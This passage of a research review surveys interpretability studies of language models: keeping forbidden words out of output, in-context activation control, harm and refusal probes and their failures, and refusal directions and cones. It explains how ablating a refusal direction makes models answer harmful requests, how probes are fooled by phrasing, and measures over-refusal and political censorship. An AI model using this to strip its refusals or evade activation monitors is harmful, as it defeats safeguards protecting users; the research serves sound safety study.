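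Another approach is to leave the word out of the prompt. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* describes a 2025 experiment with a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word often had a high probability when the researchers decoded the model's middle-to-late layers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests such models with prompts that ask for a hint but don't contain the word, so the word must come from training. This shows that a model can represent a word that appears in neither its prompt nor its output. But a model needs the word to produce a good hint, so finding the word in its layers doesn't show that avoiding a word requires keeping it active.

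### Thinking of a word while writing something else

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) separates what a model writes from what it represents while writing. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the tokens of the copied sentence and a vector for that word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their length.

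All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap usually emerged in the second half of the layers and narrowed near the end. "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as a direct instruction. The gap was much smaller or absent between statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions, so a negative word near "aquariums" does not explain the result. Even when told not to think about the word, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words that the prompt had not mentioned.

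In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of the "think about" word fell back to baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline. Lindsey interprets the lingering signal as an impulse to say the word, and its disappearance as a sign that newer models can represent a word silently. The result shows that a concept can be active in the middle of the network and have almost no direct effect on the next token. It does not show that Opus 4.1 erases forbidden words, because the model was told to think about this word.

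Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran a similar copying task on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Instead of cosine similarity, they used the projection of the residual stream $r$ onto the concept's direction, which also depends on the length of $r$:

$$p = \lVert r \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and the concept's direction. In Gemma 3 27B, "think about" raised the projection by 6.1 standard deviations of its normal variation between sentences. "Do not think about" left it at roughly the same level as when the prompt didn't mention the concept. In most other models, the projection also fell to about that level, but rarely far below it.

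The choice of measure may explain why Lindsey found a residue of the concept where Kowalski and colleagues mostly found none. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the residual stream still pointed partly toward the concept under "do not think about", so the cosine similarity stayed above baseline, but the vector became shorter, which brought the projection back down. Nobody has made the same comparison in the Claude models. Either way, the projection results make it less likely that a model must keep a forbidden concept strongly active at every word it writes.

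### Controlling activations or choosing sentences

A model that thinks of aquariums on request may be controlling its internal states, but the instruction names what it should represent. Neurofeedback experiments can avoid naming the target. In human experiments, people watch a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it without being told what it measures. In 2025, Ji-An Li and colleagues reported that language models could do something similar when shown sentences labelled according to their own activations.

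Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the models could have picked up the pattern from the text. A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 can respond by writing a kind sentence, which itself changes the model's activations. They therefore had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without telling them how it was computed. Some settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

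In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested the objection in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They asked models to raise or lower 42 different scores, most of them based on properties of the activations that are hard to guess from the text. A difference of 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. In the first experiment, one model wrote the sentences, and the score came either from its own activations or from another model's. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own 11 points. Both moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, although they had no access to those models' activations. Much of the apparent control therefore came from learning which sentences scored well.

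The second experiment kept the sentence the same, so a model could change its score only by processing the sentence differently. The researchers compared sessions with real scores to sessions with random ones, and instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it. After 30 turns, the two instructions had moved the scores apart by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. In the other seven models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

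These effects are real but tiny compared with those of "think about aquariums". The comparison is imperfect, because most of the 42 scores do not correspond to any concept a prompt could name. Still, a model that can activate a named concept on request is evidently much less able to adjust an arbitrary part of its internal state, so its control appears to depend largely on the concept being named.

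### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

A model copying a sentence about a painting is unlikely to write "aquariums" anyway, so it has little to suppress. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the model must complete "The capital of France is" without using the word "Paris". Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts of this kind and sampled 16 answers to each. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

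Rana then converted the residual stream at the decision position after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word had almost no probability before the last six of the 28 layers. For the most tempting prompts, its probability then rose whether or not the model went on to obey. It peaked about three layers from the end and dropped to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed.

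This timing fits the concentration of suppression neurons in the final layers, but Rana's breakdown by component suggests that the model obeyed mostly by promoting the forbidden word less. In the last layer, the MLP added 9.7 to the word's logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. Rana did not compare these contributions with those for other words, so they do not rule out that the model lowered the forbidden word's logit relative to those of other words.

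Rana used activation patching to get a better idea of how late the ban can act, replacing the residual stream at the decision position with the one from the same question without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, patching after any layer up to the third from last raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, while patching one layer later raised it by 0.24. The last two layers could therefore still hold the word back after patching had removed the ban's earlier effects at that position, presumably by attending to the ban in the prompt. If so, the model does not have to carry the forbidden concept from word to word, because it can look up the instruction when it needs it.

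The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model disobeyed and 13% of those where it obeyed. Attention to the forbidden word at the expense of "Do not" does not seem to explain the difference, since it was about equally common in both groups (90% and 93%). However, *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) traces a similar increase to a few middle-layer attention heads that amplify forbidden words. Rana averaged attention over all heads, which could hide the effect of a few.

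### Three ways to forbid a word

In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a target word without using any word on a list of related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used 194 Italian Taboo cards to compare three ways of imposing this ban on a language model: stating it in the prompt, blocking forbidden words during generation, and steering the residual stream away from the forbidden concepts. They tested two kinds of blocking. One used a list of tokens fixed in advance, and the other checked each complete word and sent the model back to try again if the word was forbidden.

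| Share of descriptions that followed the rules | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS 20B, with reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Words checked during generation | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Steering | about 56% | not tested | not tested |

Without any ban, 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions happened to follow the rules. In most of the remaining failures under blocking, the model used the target word itself, which the prompt had not explicitly forbidden.

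Blocking is the clearest case of keeping a word out of the output without erasing it from the model's computation, because the software sets the word's logit to minus infinity only after the last layer has finished. Steering changes the model's internal activations, but it was much less effective. For each forbidden word, the researchers picked the sparse autoencoder feature that responded most strongly to it in a short Italian sentence, then pushed the residual stream away from the average of those features at one late layer. A feature that responds to a word does not necessarily cause the model to say it, so the poor result doesn't show that removing a concept internally would fail.

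The researchers also had Gemma 3 4B guess the target from each description. The target was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of the descriptions Gemma had written with the ban in the prompt, 17.0% of those with words checked during generation and 21.1% of those written under steering. Candussio and colleagues think that steering left the underlying associations intact, which helped the model write informative clues. But over 40% of the steered descriptions broke the rules, which may also have helped the guesser, since Taboo cards forbid words that give the answer away.

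## Reading internal states: harm, moral judgement and refusal

The prompt "How do I break into a house?" contains no instruction to refuse, unlike a prompt that bans a word, so the model has to derive the refusal from the request itself. To find out how, researchers read the residual stream at a chosen layer and token and test whether they can tell from it if the request is harmful, if it is morally wrong, or if the model is about to refuse.

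### Probes and mean differences

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations,

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ is positive for one group of prompts, such as harmful ones, and negative for the other. A mean difference needs no training. It is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other,

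$$v = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

and researchers then measure how far a new activation points along $v$.

A mean difference picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups. If a model refuses every harmful prompt in the sample and answers every harmless one, $v$ mixes harm with refusal, and the sample gives no reason to name it after one rather than the other. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, subtracted average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts in six small models and called the result a refusal direction. But those two groups differ in harm whether or not the model refuses. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

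Comparisons between directions also need enough prompts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared a direction for harmful requests with one for politically sensitive topics in the model Yi-1.5-9B. The cosine similarity between the directions was 0.83 with 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, which suggested a close link, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

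### What a probe's accuracy can show

Frank's probes reached 100% accuracy on shuffled labels because they had far more weights to adjust than examples to fit. There were 48 prompts and, in Qwen3-8B, 4,096 dimensions. In the same way, a straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are labelled, as long as the points don't lie on one line. Probes trained to distinguish food from technology also scored 100%, for the same reason.

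Barez and colleagues describe a standard correction, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

That is zero for Frank's probes when they are scored on their own training prompts. In a more informative test, Frank trained each probe on prompts about five sensitive topics, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, with matched controls, and tested it on a sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of layers fixed in advance. Two of the topics had only one sensitive prompt each.

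A probe can pass this test and still rely on vocabulary or phrasing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training data, therefore also requires a comparison with the best classifier that sees only surface features of the text. It adds that a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe can't detect the property at that point.

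Harm probes do badly on such comparisons. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the datasets used in training. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100%. When the probes were trained on one set of harmful questions and tested on another, AdvBench, they detected only 0.4% to 15.2% of the harmful prompts. The researchers then kept the form of harmful prompts but replaced the content, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these as harmless. This rose to 83–100% after the prompts were reworded, so the errors came from the phrasing.

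These results are stronger evidence about the probes than about the models, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different styles. The models could still represent harm in some other way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its harm probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

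### Harmful requests that the model answers

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying the exceptions. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused the harmless question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" For each layer, they averaged the activations of two ordinary groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then scored the exceptions by which average they resembled more:

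$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. The score was calculated at the last token of the instruction and again at the last token of the template.

| Exception | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
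| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the decision position. All three models followed this pattern, although in Llama 2 7B the refusal clusters appeared only in later layers. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of exception clustered by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction.

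This pattern holds on average, but not for every request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that labels a request harmful if its score at the end of the instruction, averaged over layers, is positive. It caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2 7B. The latter two models may have answered the requests the detector missed because they never represented them as harmful, which is a different failure from representing the harm and not refusing.

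The detector also depends on its examples, much as Wang and colleagues' probes did. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the versions for Llama 3 and Qwen2 recognised between 20% and 53% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding examples from the same category raised this to 83–96%. One reason may be that these models represent different harms differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A single "harmfulness direction" therefore averages several related signals.

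### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the two directions have different effects. Steering harmless requests along either one made Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. This can't show whether their effects differ, because a model would refuse whether steering made it see the request as harmful or simply pushed it to refuse.

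The reply-inversion task distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. Each request is followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should therefore produce the agreeable-sounding answer. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many of Qwen2's replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 behaved similarly.

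The comparison is complicated because the researchers changed the location of the added vector as well as its direction. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. That failed attempt shows that moving the instruction's activations along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of the request. But part of the contrast in the main experiment may come from adding a vector right before the reply, where anything that favours negative openings would favour "No".

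Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, later flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements by adding a harmfulness direction. Doing the same in Llama 3.1 8B flipped 23%, but a stricter version that matched the vector's length and included random directions as a control flipped none. The evidence that this direction carries a judgement of harm is therefore better for Qwen than for Llama. Zhao and colleagues present their own work, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as an existence proof.

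### The same detection with different answers

If models represent harm and refusal separately, detecting that a request is sensitive shouldn't determine the reply. Frank compared four models on political topics that are sensitive in China. Probes detected this sensitivity in all four, with held-out accuracy of 93.8–99.0%. Human reviewers then classified 128 answers to questions in Chinese, and each answer could fall into more than one category.

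| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini had the same probe accuracy but answered very differently. Frank calls the process between detection and reply "routing" and argues that routing, rather than detection, determines what the user sees. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the censorship, because the two models that produced the most propaganda never refused.

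Differences in knowledge could explain some of this. Phi-4-mini got facts wrong in 19% of its answers, so it may sometimes have been evasive because it knew little. Comparing one model's answers across languages avoids that problem. GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, so it evidently had the information, but it refused 18.8% of them when asked in Chinese, including questions about Tiananmen.

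The 128 answers are limited evidence because the Chinese set had only 16 questions, and half of the answers came from runs with a control ablation that left the overall results unchanged. Reviewers agreed well on what counted as propaganda but only moderately on evasion. The probe accuracies come from a separate set of 48 prompts, so Frank didn't directly measure how well the models detected sensitivity in the Chinese questions. The differences between the models are still large enough to support the general conclusion that detecting sensitivity doesn't determine how a model responds.

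Political sensitivity also seems to be a different signal from harm. Frank found that the directions for the two were almost unrelated in four of five models. In GLM-4, they were close in early layers (a cosine of 0.93) when the political prompts covered a narrow set of topics, but the cosine fell to 0.16 with a broader set.

### A narrow decision position

A model might also refuse because it judges a request to be morally wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this mainly on OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Collections of short stories, fables and everyday statements each gave a direction, the mean difference in activations between morally loaded and neutral passages. These three directions define what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. The refusal direction was the mean difference in activations between requests the model refused and those it answered, measured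 at the decision position. A judgement direction, measured at the same position, separated approving from disapproving moral verdicts.

The obvious next step is to measure how much of the refusal direction lies inside the moral subspace. At the decision position this doesn't work, because activations there vary in very few ways. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

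where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal axis. If ten axes share the variance equally, the ratio is 10, and if one axis has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. At the decision position it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. In the first three models, the tokens of the text itself gave values between about 27 and 97. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, but at this position they effectively use 8 to 15.

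Unrelated directions overlap by chance in a space this small. A random direction in $d$ equally used dimensions has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length inside a subspace of $k$ dimensions. For a three-dimensional subspace, that is about 0.03 when $d$ is 4,096 and 0.45 when $d$ is 14.7. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, checked the test on three directions known to be moral by projecting each onto the other two. The moral directions scored 0.40–0.47, while random directions with the same variance as the activations reached 0.557 at the 95th percentile. Since the test can't distinguish a moral direction from a random one, a low score for refusal doesn't mean that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

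The same test can fail at other positions for a different reason. In Qwen2.5, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance at the text's tokens, so nearly all random directions drawn to match that variance pointed along it. These random directions scored up to 0.92. The main remedy is to rescale each dimension by its own spread.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that comparing two directions from the decision position remains valid. The cosine similarity between refusal and judgement was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5, all below the 95th percentile for random pairs (0.41, 0.51 and 0.42). In 15 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{15}$, or ±0.26, so 0.10 is an ordinary chance value. These results show no sign of a strong link between refusal and judgement, and no sign that training pushed the two apart, although Reblitz-Richardson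 interprets the OLMo-3 and Llama results as active separation.

### How much moral content refusal depends on

Activation patching offers a way around the geometry. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. A full patch replaces the activation $x$ from one request with $\tilde{x}$ from its partner. A restricted patch changes only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

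$$x' = x + P_k(\tilde{x} - x)$$

Here $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ most prominent directions in the contrast between moral and neutral text. These directions span a broader version of the moral subspace, with up to 16 dimensions. The transfer is the restricted patch's effect divided by the full patch's effect, calculated separately for movement along the refusal and judgement directions.

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
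|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

As more moral directions were patched, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Patching only the harmfulness direction transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm but only slightly to the wider moral content that the model uses for moral judgement.

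The evidence supports the negative half of that conclusion better than the positive half. If the harmfulness direction transfers a third of the effect, something else must account for much of the rest, and about 76% of the effect lies outside even the widest moral subspace. Many attention heads write to refusal at this position, and the experiment doesn't identify most of what they respond to. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harmfulness direction from the moral subspace, the remaining patch still moved refusal about half as much as the whole subspace had, but that effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

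The sample is also small. The first 23 pairs showed the pattern clearly, but the 19 pairs added later were inconclusive on their own. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap between the two columns at each step. For the original three-dimensional subspace, the gap was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Distinguishing this gap from zero would take about 140 pairs. The claim therefore rests on the refusal curve staying flat and on its interval at 16 directions ending well below 0.66. That comparison ignores the uncertainty in the 0.66.

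These numbers all measure movement along internal directions, not replies. In a separate test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe ones, so it is hard to use this model to connect the internal signal to behaviour.

### Three other models

In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method gave a transfer of 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, and the harmfulness direction alone transferred 0.59 to refusal. Refusal in this model seems to draw on broad moral content. Reblitz-Richardson measured Llama at layer 12 because its refusal appeared to be already settled by layer 16, where the main OLMo-3 results come from. At layer 12, OLMo-3's transfer was 0.43 to refusal and 0.53 to judgement. Moral content still affects refusal considerably more in Llama than in OLMo-3, but the wide gap between refusal and judgement in OLMo-3 depends heavily on the layer.

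The results for Qwen2.5 7B are inconclusive. Its transfer to refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harmfulness direction alone, so refusal probably responds to something beyond that direction. The gap to judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, based on only 19 pairs.

The evidence for GPT-OSS 20B is only correlational. During its chain of thought, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the request, the similarity to harmfulness was 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts this because both directions came from largely the same contrast between prompts, which makes a high value almost automatic. The four models also differ in family, size and type of training, so comparing them can't explain why refusal in Llama would draw on more moral content than refusal in OLMo-3.

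## Changing internal states: one refusal direction or several

Probes and mean differences show what information a researcher can read from the residual stream, but the model may not use that information. To test whether a direction affects refusal, researchers change it and see what the model writes. Most of this work builds on a 2024 experiment in which changing one direction switched refusal on and off. Researchers have since found many other directions with the same effect. These might belong to separate mechanisms or all feed into the same one. It is also uncertain whether a model relies on any of them when researchers aren't changing its internal states.

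### The single-direction experiment

Arditi and colleagues started from the mean difference $v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$, computed from 128 instructions of each kind. As the previous section explained, this contrast mixes harm with refusal. It also gives a different vector for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. To choose one vector per model, they tested them all on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that best prevented refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing little else.

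For the ablation, they scaled this vector to length 1, which gives $r$, and applied the projection from the first section, $h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, to each residual stream vector $h$. In a two-dimensional residual stream with $h = (5, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the amount of $h$ along $r$ is $5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 3.8$. Subtracting $3.8r = (2.28, 3.04)$ leaves $(2.72, -2.04)$, which changes both coordinates but removes only the part of $h$ along $r$.

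To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers ablated it at every layer and token position, so that later layers could not write it back. To test whether it was sufficient, they added the original vector $v$ at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. They ran both tests on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Ablation sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones.

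This is strong evidence that one direction can control refusal in models of very different sizes, but weaker evidence that it is the only direction that can. If a refusal depends on several steps in sequence, interrupting any one of them prevents it, so a successful ablation does not rule out other directions that would work equally well. The selection procedure also looked for a vector that passes both tests. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best.

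### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless prompts, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

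The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the mean difference, with fewer side effects. Ablating the mean difference usually does little harm to a model's general abilities, but it lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell by 8.3 points when the mean difference was ablated and by 4.4 when the trained direction was. The mean difference therefore seems to include some information that has little to do with refusing.

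The researchers then trained several directions at once, each at right angles to the others, and required every mixture of them to control refusal as well. Such a set of mixtures is a cone:

$$\left\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

where $b_1$ to $b_N$ are the trained directions and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two directions pointing right and up on a sheet of paper, the cone is the upper right quarter of the sheet. Negative amounts are excluded because a step backwards along one direction could cancel a step forwards along another.

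All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested had cones with up to five dimensions. The researchers checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became much less effective at controlling refusal as the number of dimensions grew, so the claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal is only approximately true of cones with more dimensions. The decline was slower in larger Qwen models. This may be because their residual streams have more room for distinct directions, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

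Finding a cone is not enough to show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because a single mechanism can produce one. Suppose a later component triggers a refusal when the sum of two coordinates is high enough. Adding 1 to either coordinate raises the sum by 1, and so does adding a half to each. The two axes are at right angles, and every positive mixture of them promotes refusal through the same mechanism.

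The experiments give some evidence that the directions have different effects. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. With a few tries, this changed more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of replies with a single direction. With many tries the advantage disappeared, because random sampling alone then produced most of the changes.

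### Representational independence

Two directions at right angles do not interfere with each other at the moment of ablation. If $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and $a \cdot b = 0$, then removing $b$ leaves the amount along $a$ as it was:

$$a \cdot \left(h - (b \cdot h)\,b\right) = a \cdot h$$

The next layer can undo this separation by making the second coordinate depend on the first, even though their axes are at right angles. Suppose $h = (4, 1)$, and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. Normally the second coordinate becomes $1 + 2 = 3$. Ablating the first coordinate doesn't immediately change the second, but the next layer then adds nothing to it, so it stays at 1.

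Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in practice. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the mean-difference direction, ablated each in turn, and measured how closely the activations for 128 harmful instructions aligned with the other. In both cases, this alignment weakened in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Directions $a$ and $b$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

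$$\cos(h^{(l)}, a) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-b}, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h^{(l)}, b) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-a}, b)$$

where $h_{-b}$ is the residual stream in a run with $b$ ablated. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere later in the model. The researchers added this condition to the training as a penalty, so the directions they found satisfy it approximately. Each new direction also had to be independent of the mean difference and of all the earlier ones.

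Several such independent directions still affected refusal much more than random vectors did, although each was less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as more of them were ablated together, so they are not fully redundant. Ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the mean difference alone. Ablating additional mean-difference directions from other layers gave no such improvement.

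It is harder to say whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms. The training pushed all of them towards the same example replies, which the researchers had generated with the help of the mean-difference direction. The researchers acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the directions could become. The criterion also compares the directions only with each other, at the last token. Two directions could leave each other unchanged and still feed the same later component, as in the example of the two coordinates.

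### Eleven categories of refusal

A model can decline for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 11 categories. Some prompts concerned crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Others were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). One category covered over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. For each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, they computed a mean difference from 32 prompts that called for a refusal or something similar and 32 ordinary ones.

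In Gemma, directions from different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the incomplete and impossible requests formed another, but the prompts also differ in topic, which may account for some of this pattern. Most of the directions also share a pool of ordinary prompts, which makes them look somewhat more alike than separate pools would.

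The researchers then steered the models along each direction, using 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones. Despite their different angles, nearly all the directions made the models refuse more prompts of both kinds. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering. At the highest strength in Gemma, all 11 directions made the model refuse almost every prompt, but any strong enough push towards refusal would do the same, so we can't infer much from this about how similar the directions are. Results at lower strengths are more informative. Each cell below gives the share of prompts refused, first for those that called for refusal and then for harmless ones.

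| Steering direction (Gemma 2 9B) | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |

At strength 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% across the 11 directions. The directions produced roughly the same pairs of rates, but at different strengths. For example, the crime direction at strength 30 and the treating-as-a-person direction at strength 60 gave nearly the same pair. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, and the data fit that description if some directions turn the knob further than others at the same strength.

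The comparison between directions is probably more reliable than any single refusal rate. The researchers designed the test so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless prompts, but in the corresponding measurements for Llama, the unsteered model refused 26%.

The effects of ablation were less uniform. On a pool of refused prompts from all 11 categories, ablating a single category's direction changed 0–14% of refusals in Gemma, 14–39% in Llama and 1–74% in Qwen. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories changed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a component. If each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part, averaging would help to isolate the shared part because the specific parts partly cancel.

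In another test, however, ablating the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests, but refusal rates for incomplete or impossible requests were still about 30–50%. This result is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where most prompts were also safety-related and Gemma's safety direction changed only 1.8% of refusals. The size of the common component is therefore much less certain than it might seem from the steering results.

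The directions also changed how a model refused. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand the question. When they steered it along the direction for treating the model as a person, all 25 of its replies in a test of refusal style cited the limits of an AI. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. Steering along the second direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals (48% of replies in Llama and 64% in Qwen), and steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests stopped it from refusing in 60% of cases.

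### Content-safety language and deflection

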